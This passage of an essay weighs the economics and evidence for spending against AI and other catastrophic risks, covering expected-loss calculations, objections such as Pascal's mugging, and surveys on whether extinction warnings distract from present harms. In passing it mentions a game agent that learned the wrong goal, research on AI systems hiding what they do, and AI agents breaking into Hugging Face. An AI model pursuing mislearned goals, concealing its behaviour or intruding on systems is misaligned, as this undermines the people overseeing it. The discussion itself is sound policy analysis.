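In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of calculation to the United States. Their package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

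A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the package's cost.

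The 0.1-point figure is the most open to doubt. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar because they think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand ways the decade might plausibly go. On their other assumptions, the package's costs would exceed its benefits if the true figure were below about 0.06 points. AI accounts for no more than $10 billion of the cost, and that part would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Nobody could check whether $10 billion of research would do this, though it's easy to believe that it could.

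Whether the money would do more good elsewhere depends on who is spending it. Before discounting, the package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, and Shulman and Thornley say that many transport and environmental regulations cost more per life saved. The package would also save foreigners, and if their lives count equally, it saves about 5 million lives at $80,000 each. But the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that preventing malaria can save a life for roughly $5,000. So an American government comparing the package with its own road-safety rules has a good reason to fund it, while a donor who can send money anywhere has a weaker reason, unless the package works much better than the minimum or the donor also cares about people who would otherwise never be born.

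The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones multiplies that value by how effective the spending would be. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, that spending could at most halve this risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would cut it by a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of national income every year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing.

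That is an enormous figure, and it depends heavily on guesses. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. In about 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1% of national income, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing. These proportions reflect the ranges that Jones chose, so the 33% isn't the chance that spending is pointless. The conditions that make it best to spend nothing are more informative. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1% and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero if the spending is ineffective enough, because even a large danger doesn't justify paying for precautions that don't work.

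### How much evidence a danger needs

A person has to notice a danger and look into it before putting numbers on it. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should demand before they take it seriously. Emergency doctors already treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart attacks, accepting many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts, in contrast, demand strong evidence before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

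Price's main example of ignoring the rule is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the agency's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

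Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, as a very crude guide to the most risk people should accept from AI that might kill everybody. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected toll of 800 deaths, and few people would call an industry safe if it killed 800 people.

Price uses the argument against Nature's 2023 editorial, which opposed talk of an AI doomsday. Price thinks that dismissing so large a danger requires great confidence, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to justify it. That seems a fair criticism of the dismissal, but it doesn't address the editorial's complaint about priorities. A danger can be serious enough to investigate without being serious enough to come first. Investigating is usually much cheaper than a full programme of precautions, so a much smaller probability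 can justify it. Price doesn't say how small a probability is enough, and somebody has to decide, because there are more imaginable disasters than people to investigate them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

One reason not to wait for better evidence is that it may come too late to use. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

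Early precautions remove more of the risk per dollar than late ones, but they are less well aimed because people have to choose them while they know least about the probability and the loss, the two quantities in the expected-loss rule. Price cites a related warning from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that decisions made now may narrow the choices people have later. For instance, a water company that installs control equipment without proper security may have to keep using it for decades.

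The Collingridge dilemma is often used to argue for early action, but it also shows how early action can go wrong. Collingridge's example is a British Royal Commission from the first years of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners were thinking ahead but missed nearly everything that mattered. Collingridge concluded that people should make decisions they could easily correct once they learned more, not that they should forecast better.

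This is useful advice about most technologies, because people can still correct most mistakes after making them. Superintelligence could be an exception if the people who fear it are right. In that case, Collingridge's approach would favour keeping the ability to stop or change direction, even if that has drawbacks, over planning in detail for one imagined future.

### Whether the danger belongs on the list

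Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, thinks people never had enough reason to single out superintelligence (*We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, 2014). The singularity is the idea that machines cleverer than people will rapidly improve themselves, with consequences nobody can foresee. Winfield accuses those who worry about it of "privileging the hypothesis", which means picking one possibility out of many and dwelling on it without evidence favouring it over the rest.

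Winfield illustrates the mistake with faster-than-light travel. Suppose somebody asks you to consider that people might invent it within a century, then describes all the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. By the end you may want to stop the research at once and forget about climate change, even though you have heard no reason to expect the invention.

This is a serious problem for Price's low bar, which any story with a bad enough ending would clear. To answer the objection, defenders of the worry need evidence about superintelligence in particular, and they now have some. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with well-tested physics, whereas human brains show that matter can be arranged to think at least as well as people do, and large companies are spending heavily to build machines that think better. There is also evidence that machines can learn the wrong goals. Shulman and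 Thornley describe a program that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept heading right, so it had evidently learned to go right rather than to look for coins.

Expert opinion is weaker evidence. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. They also note that small changes in wording shifted the answers implausibly far in an earlier survey. The 5% shows that many people in the field don't dismiss the danger, but it would be a mistake to calculate expected losses from it as if it were an accident rate.

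Winfield's charge remains stronger against the singularity than against superintelligence in general. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of machines quickly improving themselves to many times human intelligence rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported. Someone can agree and still think that machines may overtake people gradually, which would leave more time to prepare. Winfield hasn't been persuaded of either danger. In the science café talk *AI and why we should all be worried* (2025), Winfield says flatly that AI itself does not pose an existential threat, and spends most of the talk on energy, water and badly paid workers.

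The charge hardly applies to cyber war, since states and criminals have already broken into the kinds of systems that people are worried about.

### Whether the argument would forbid everything

Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, raises a different objection in *Apocalyptomania*. He points out that every innovation carries some tiny risk of a catastrophe nobody has imagined yet. Penicillin saved millions of lives, but it helped to produce bacteria that resist antibiotics. If a possible apocalypse counts as an infinite loss, even the smallest chance of one outweighs any benefit, and people should never invent anything. Howard calls this way of arguing the "apocalypse fallacy".

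Howard is right that a rule which forbids everything is useless. But the expected-loss rule works with finite losses, and Shulman and Thornley use only those. Some precautions also fail their rule. They calculate that paying $1 trillion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone.

An unknown catastrophe also differs from one with a mechanism that people can describe. A new battery might somehow lead to disaster, but abandoning it might too, so these vague possibilities give no reason to favour either choice. Physicists could describe how a particle collider might make a small black hole, which gave them something to check. Howard advised doing more calculations about the collider, but not stopping it merely because the probability wasn't zero. A defender of Price's low bar could fully accept that advice.

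Howard also attacks the numbers themselves, calling probability estimates for events that have never happened "pure fiction" that lets people reach whatever conclusion they like and present it as science. Jones's results range from nothing to a large share of national income, which does little to dispel that suspicion. Price replies that people who must choose have nothing better to work with, since doing nothing is also a choice that depends on a guess about the odds. Even Howard tells people to "weigh the odds as best one can". They disagree mainly about how much authority a calculation should have when its inputs are guesses. Such a calculation can show which guess matters most, as with the 0.1 points for Shulman and Thornley, but it shouldn't end an argument.

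As evidence that people can't predict technology, Howard cites a 1937 report to President Roosevelt that missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers. That record should make anybody equally cautious about predicting superintelligence and about ruling it out. Howard then said that nobody was trying to build a general-purpose AI because the market had no use for one, and that forecast failed too.

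### Pascal's mugging

A large enough finite loss can cause the same problem as an infinite one. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can always name a bigger number, and that number can grow much faster than the probability of the threat being true shrinks. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, would not hand over the money but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

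*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

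In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub wants a free pint and, instead of claiming magical powers, argues from plausible facts about the far future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's survival. This version is more troubling because some real arguments for reducing existential risk also multiply a huge number of possible future people by a very small chance of helping them.

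Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are much larger than Pascal's. This is true, but it only partly meets the objection, because a decision should depend on how much it would change the probability. Someone may think the chance of disaster is 5% and that a $50 donation changes it by less than one part in a billion.

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, where one person's action is also very unlikely to make the difference. A single vote is unlikely to change the result because many people vote, but votes together do decide elections. By contrast, the mugger's promise is unlikely to come true because his story is unbelievable. Donating to a research programme is like voting if the programme works. If it has no believable way of working, donating is more like handing over Pascal's wallet, however many future people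 the programme's supporters mention.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. This is sensible advice when the estimate is a probability as small as 1 in 10 quadrillion, because the chance of having made an error is much larger than that.

Shulman and Thornley observe that valuing all possible future people would require a government to impose extreme sacrifices on citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democracy could keep this up. They avoid this problem by counting what people alive today would pay for their own safety. Pascal's mugging is therefore a good objection to arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future people, but a poor one to the claim that a government should spend some of its budget on pandemics, AI safety or the security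 of its power grid.

### Fear of the worst case and the risks of precautions

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more practical worry. He argues that strong feelings, such as fear, make people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. In one experiment he discusses, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the possible loss was $20 in cash, the answers were $1 and $18, much closer to what the expected-loss rule would suggest.

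If voters think about rogue machines as these people thought about the shock, governments will overspend on protection against whatever is easiest to picture. The expected-loss rule partly corrects this, because applying it requires considering the probability. But the rule helps only if frightened people use it, and vivid scenarios of extinction or national blackouts may make them less likely to do so.

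In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein adds that precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against anything that might cause serious harm would often forbid the precaution too. One of Howard's blog posts has a good example from the oil industry. Without enough pipelines, producers in North Dakota sent their crude by rail, and in 2013 a train carrying it exploded in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed at least 42 people. People who block a pipeline because it might leak have to consider how the oil will be moved instead.

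Precautions against AI and cyber war could also create new risks. Laws that slow down the most careful AI companies might let careless ones overtake them, and Johansmeyer fears that military preparations will provoke an escalation. The calculation should include such risks. If a precaution creates a probability q of some other loss M, it is worthwhile only when p × L × f is greater than C + q × M. This test can rule out a dramatic precaution but still allow a modest one, such as teaching a water company's staff to run the pumps by hand, which is unlikely to provoke an adversary. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein still defends a limited principle of precaution against catastrophes, one that takes account of costs.

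### What to do when nobody knows the odds

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree on some precautions. The easiest to agree on are no-regret measures, which would be worth taking even if the disaster had no chance of happening.

Shulman and Thornley show that the pandemic measures in their package are worth funding. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth about $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. The same vaccines and monitoring would also help against a much worse, engineered disease, but nobody has to estimate how likely that is to justify the spending.

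Tested backups and practice at running equipment by hand are useful even if cyber war never happens. There are fewer such no-regret measures against superintelligence. Protecting AI companies from thieves is one, and letting outsiders test their systems is probably another. Research on how to control a machine far more intelligent than its makers would be much less useful if nobody ever built one, so anyone who supports it has to defend a view about how likely such a machine is.

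Another approach is to look for a plan that does reasonably well in many different futures, even if it's not the best in any of them. For example, a water company might have three choices. The invented figures below show the total it would pay for the precaution and any damage, in millions of dollars.

| | Nothing happens | Ransomware attack | Attack by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 20 | 60 |
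| Backups and manual controls, costing 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Specialist defences, costing 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Backups and manual controls are the best choice only if there is a ransomware attack, but they are never more than $6 million worse than the best choice. Having no precautions could be $46 million worse, and specialist defences $10 million worse. Even if the company ignores ransomware and considers only the other two futures, backups and manual controls are still the cheapest choice on average if the chance of a state attack is between about 5% and 57%. The managers can therefore disagree widely about how likely a state attack is and still approve the same plan.

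A plan for several possible futures is only as good as the list of futures behind it. The 1908 Royal Commission that Collingridge describes thought the most serious problem with the motor car was dust from untarred roads, so it might have listed three futures that differed only in the amount of dust.

People can also pay to find out more before they commit to a precaution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real and would cause $100 billion of damage, and a $20 billion programme would prevent all of it. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the programme isn't worth buying on present evidence. If a $1 billion study could establish whether the danger is real, the government would buy the programme only if it was needed. Its expected bill would be $1 billion plus a tenth of $20 billion, or $3 billion, which is well below the $10 billion expected loss from doing nothing. This is the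 best argument for requiring less evidence to investigate a danger than to act on it.

A study is worth paying for only if it can finish in time and some possible result would change the decision about how to prepare. Research into whether today's AI systems hide what they are doing may meet both conditions. A study that could produce results only after somebody had built a superintelligence would finish too late for any result to change that decision.

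The advice to "wait for more evidence" can apply to adopting a technology, although people usually apply it to taking precautions. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are irreversible. Delay would make patients wait longer for any cures that AI might find. But a government can close a safety laboratory that turns out to be unnecessary, while it may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous machine.

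## Experiments and surveys on whether one worry displaces another

Someone could accept that many precautions are worthwhile and still object that warnings about superintelligence make people care less about wrongful arrests and lost jobs. Researchers can test this claim because it concerns how people react to what they read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests it most directly, in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people.

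### What reading about extinction did

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to choose what to test after seeing the results.

In each experiment, three groups read five headlines each, along with the opening lines of the stories. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

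Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people's answers might reflect both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and impact if the harm occurred. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

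In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange, since human extinction would presumably be worse than any amount of biased hiring. The 1-to-10 scale may be too short to express the difference. Whatever the reason, such ratings are unsuitable as a measure of the loss in an expected-loss calculation.

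The extinction headlines did make people take extinction a little more seriously. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. On the ten-point scale that Study 3 also used, the rise was too uncertain to count. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
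|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, three or four would pass that test by luck. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

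Six of the seven changes are positive. They would be negative if extinction stories distracted people from immediate harm. Only the rise in Study 1 is statistically significant. In that study, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 seems to conflict with the claim in the article's title. Its p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold, but that is too small a miss to justify ignoring the result. Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the fall. It found a rise of 0.11 points, and its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is compatible with a fall of nearly 0.2 but not one of 0.42. However, two differences between the studies might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one immediate harm, whereas people in Study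 3 were all American and rated every harm on the list.

The fall may also have been real but had little to do with people running out of worry. After five stories about the end of humanity, a biased hiring program could seem less important by comparison without seeming any less likely. In Study 2, the rated likelihood of immediate harms rose, if anything. Critics of AI doom could reasonably call the fall a distraction, but it was a mild one, since 0.42 points is about 5% of the distance from 1 to 10. Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

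The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about smaller problems. They are much weaker evidence about attention, because the questionnaire made everybody think about immediate harms by asking about them. The experiments did not test what happens when a newspaper reader spends ten minutes on an article about rogue machines and never reaches the one about wrongful arrests.

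The participants also had no budget to divide or law to draft, and they saw the headlines only once before answering. Months of coverage might reduce their interest in present harms, or it might make them more suspicious of AI in general, as the rise in Study 1 hints. The answers also date from 2024, before the alarm of September 2026, and people who now find extinction more believable might react more strongly to such headlines.

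### The pool of worry and the pool of attention

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls. According to this hypothesis, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others.

Early studies gave some support to the idea that one worry displaces another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes one in which Argentine farmers were less concerned about politics when they were more concerned about the climate. It also describes studies that found less concern about climate change in Britain and America after the 2008 financial crisis. But a recession lasts for years, and many other things can change people's minds about the climate in that time.

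Covid-19 was a better test because it gave people an enormous new worry within weeks. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports on two surveys about climate change, with 1,858 British residents answering both. The first happened to take place in April 2019, before the pandemic, and the second took place in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown.

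Concern about the climate had hardly changed. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change showed no significant difference. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% chose Covid-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 33% chose Covid-19 and 55% chose climate change.

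The year between the two surveys also included school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern about the climate while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues found no significant link between hearing about such events and changing one's mind. A third of the original 2,777 respondents didn't take the second survey, which could also have hidden a decline in concern if people who had stopped caring about the climate were more likely to drop out.

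The topics people tweeted about changed during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues searched almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of tweets contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064% did, while 1.5% contained "covid". People stuck at home may have tweeted more overall, but total tweeting would have had to more than double to keep the number of tweets about the climate steady.

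In another Twitter study that Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite, Smirnov and Hsieh counted tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. The number fell even though Twitter had gained users, and it was lower on days with more Covid cases and deaths. The remaining climate tweets also contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh interpret these findings as support for the finite pool of worry.

Tweets are not enough to support that reading. They show what people chose to write about that day, and a person can go on worrying about the climate while writing about hospitals. The loss of fearful language is better evidence, but if the most anxious people on Twitter switched to writing about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if nobody had become less worried about the climate.

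Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, avoided this problem by measuring worry and attention separately, which also let them test the finite pool of attention. They asked people in the United States, Italy and China what they worried about and paid attention to, and tracked the news and Twitter. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. A separate survey that followed a large group of Americans over time had the same result. Worry about the two threats even tended to rise together. Weber co-wrote the paper, which makes it more persuasive, since researchers seldom look for evidence against their own hypotheses.

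Other studies have mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek list one that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and another that found a rise in several European countries. Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned Covid-19 or Russian aggression than after one about the climate alone. This is the most useful result for critics of alarm, and it measures support for policy, which is closer to action than worry is. But a German experiment by Rinscheid and Koos about the war in Ukraine found no drop in people's willingness to support climate action.

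These studies concern whether a present emergency displaces worry about a slower danger, whereas the distraction argument about AI is that an imagined danger displaces present ones. This difference probably weakens the argument as it applies to worry. A disease that kept people at home for months barely reduced their worry about the climate, so articles about superintelligent machines, which nobody has built, seem unlikely to make them stop worrying about their jobs.

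The comparison is less reassuring for attention. Attention to one threat evidently can displace attention to another, which is a premise of the argument from limited attention. Bigger subjects presumably displace more. "Covid" was appearing in British tweets about ten times as often as "climate" had before the pandemic, so a smaller scare might displace much less.

### When the other threat is a war

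A pandemic might be too mild a test, since most people in the British survey were not in immediate danger. Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied Ukraine, where the competing worry was war. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in government-controlled areas. They asked people to rate the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, and to say how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. More than half gave the war a 10, meaning their lives had changed completely.

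The people worst affected by the war worried most about the climate, whereas they should have worried least if worry comes from a finite pool. After adjusting for age, sex and region, their odds of being highly rather than slightly worried were 2.35 times those of people who rated the war's effect at 5 or below. The difference looks less dramatic in percentages, with 56% of the worst-affected group highly worried, compared with 44% of the least affected. Among people who answered 6 to 9, the figure was 40%, so worry about the climate did not rise steadily with the effect of the war.

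Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe crisis can make people more alert to other dangers. That may be right, but a single survey can't establish it. They had no figures from before the war, so the two groups may always have differed. Some people also tend to give extreme answers, and would choose both "my life changed completely" and "very worried" for that reason alone. And a family whose power station has been bombed has practical reasons to fear a cold winter or a storm. The finding does count against a strictly finite pool of worry, which would have produced a clear difference in the opposite direction.

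### Fear of cyberattacks

There is much less research on whether fear of cyber war displaces other worries. Researchers have mostly studied where the fear comes from and what keeps it going.

In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. After the attack, people who already thought of cyberattacks as threatening felt significantly more threatened, while those who had thought them harmless became more confident that they were harmless. Dor and colleagues conclude that even minor incidents strengthen the belief in cyber doom among people who already hold it, which may help to explain why the belief has survived so many years without a catastrophe.

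*Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread* (Gomez and Villar, 2018) reports an experiment on how people judge cyber threats they know little about. Gomez and Villar argue that inexperience creates uncertainty, and that uncertain decision-makers fall back on preconceptions about cyberspace that may be wrong. If so, a minister who pictures cyber attacks as city-wide blackouts may picture one even when the actual incident is a stolen database. This could distort spending without changing how much the minister worries about ordinary crime, so a survey about displaced worry would not detect it.

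Most people don't seem very worried about cybersecurity. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how the public reacts to cyber and physical attacks, cites research by Kostyuk and Wayne that found individual concern about cybersecurity to be low and hard to change. Officials may therefore struggle to frighten people into changing their passwords. The study also cites survey work in which people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of cyber war will make the public demand a real war.

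### Whether fear makes people act

Even if a worry doesn't displace others, it can be useless if nobody acts on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

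Jobs was the top-ranked theme, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, in fourth place.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously and say early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see those messages fail. But they were also arguing for campaigns on everyday harms, and the result suits that strategy very well.

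The test ranked messages against each other, so one had to come last however persuasive it was. Without a control group that saw no message, it can't show whether the extinction messages persuaded people a little, had no effect or put people off. It also recorded what people found compelling without requiring them to act on it, such as by signing something. The focus groups also suggest caution about the winning message, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the problem as political and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

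Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death, but they admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The best evidence from other subjects gives their explanation little support. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles on messages meant to frighten people into doing something. Of the 248 samples in the analysis, 89 had seen a message that mentioned death. The team tested three predictions about when mentioning death should make a message work better or worse, all drawn from the same psychological theory that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on, and found support for none of them.

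The campaigners also suggest that nobody has personal experience of a runaway machine, which is a more convincing explanation. They mention an apparent counter-example, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many could remember bombed cities. If this explanation is right, extinction messages may do better once AI has caused a disaster that people can picture. The test took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and somebody should repeat it.

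Frightening messages in general are modestly effective. Across all their samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people who saw one scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher on the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than people who saw a milder message or none. This means the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the reader, and when they asked for something people could do once, such as getting vaccinated, rather than repeatedly, such as exercising.

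According to an influential theory, fear works only if people also believe they can do something about the danger. Otherwise they manage the fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) supported a version of this. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also gave people confidence in the remedy, and produced the most defensiveness when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues, with far more data, agreed that such reassurance makes frightening messages more effective. But they found no sign that messages without it backfire, so the claim that fear works only with reassurance is too strong.

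A message can reassure readers that a remedy works ("this vaccine prevents tetanus") or that they are capable of carrying it out ("choosing a secure password is easy"). Earlier reviews had mostly lumped the two together. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated them in 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Frightening messages had a stronger effect when they said that the remedy worked, but telling people that they could do it made no difference. One possible reason is that people already know how to carry out most of the remedies in such studies. If so, the result might not apply to harder tasks such as securing a company's network.

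These averages mostly describe what people say they think or intend. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. The outcome that matters is whether people got vaccinated, and only one of the studies checked this. It found that adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated, though one study can't outweigh the rest.

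In 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a drama about a cyberattack that cuts off power across the United States. Lawson and colleagues analysed what viewers wrote on Twitter as they watched. *Does Fear Work?*, by the insurance broker GrECo, reports that some viewers expressed more concern and urgency, but uses the film to illustrate how fear can backfire. The tweets can't establish that it backfired here, because the viewers chose to watch and there was no comparison group.

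Research on frightening messages suggests that a warning might be more useful when it comes with a promise that a specific action will work. People told to store two weeks of drinking water have a clear task that will plainly help if the taps run dry. A headline about machines killing everyone within a decade gives readers nothing to do. A campaigner can add a petition, but can't honestly promise that signing it will work.

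Legislators and water company managers may be able to act on a warning that leaves a householder feeling helpless, because they can order an audit or pay for manual controls. Hardly any of the experiments on fear have tested people like them.

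## Where press, research and government attention has gone

Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments or newspapers to read about extinction, so they have to judge institutions by records that anyone can count, such as news articles, scientific papers, laws and grants. If fear of superintelligence has moved attention or money away from immediate harms, work on those harms should have shrunk, or at least grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

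### An early check in 2023

Erich Grunewald did some of this counting in 2023, after warnings of extinction were widely reported that spring, because hardly anyone on either side had offered evidence about whether such warnings distract from immediate harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to people who worry about extinction than to people who work on immediate harms.

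Grunewald tested whether concern about extinction distracts from immediate harms by looking at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of campaigners on immediate harms, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. The policies were mostly evidence against distraction. President Biden's executive order was one example, and members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was an exception, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of distraction but gave it less weight than the executive order, because an international summit is a natural place to discuss a danger that would affect every country.

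For the searches, Grunewald built a simple causal model. It assumes that general interest in AI drives searches about extinction and also searches about, say, copyright. It then estimates how much difference interest in extinction makes once general interest in AI is accounted for. The estimates are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for each topic normally vary. These are six of the 14 topics:

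| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% range | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
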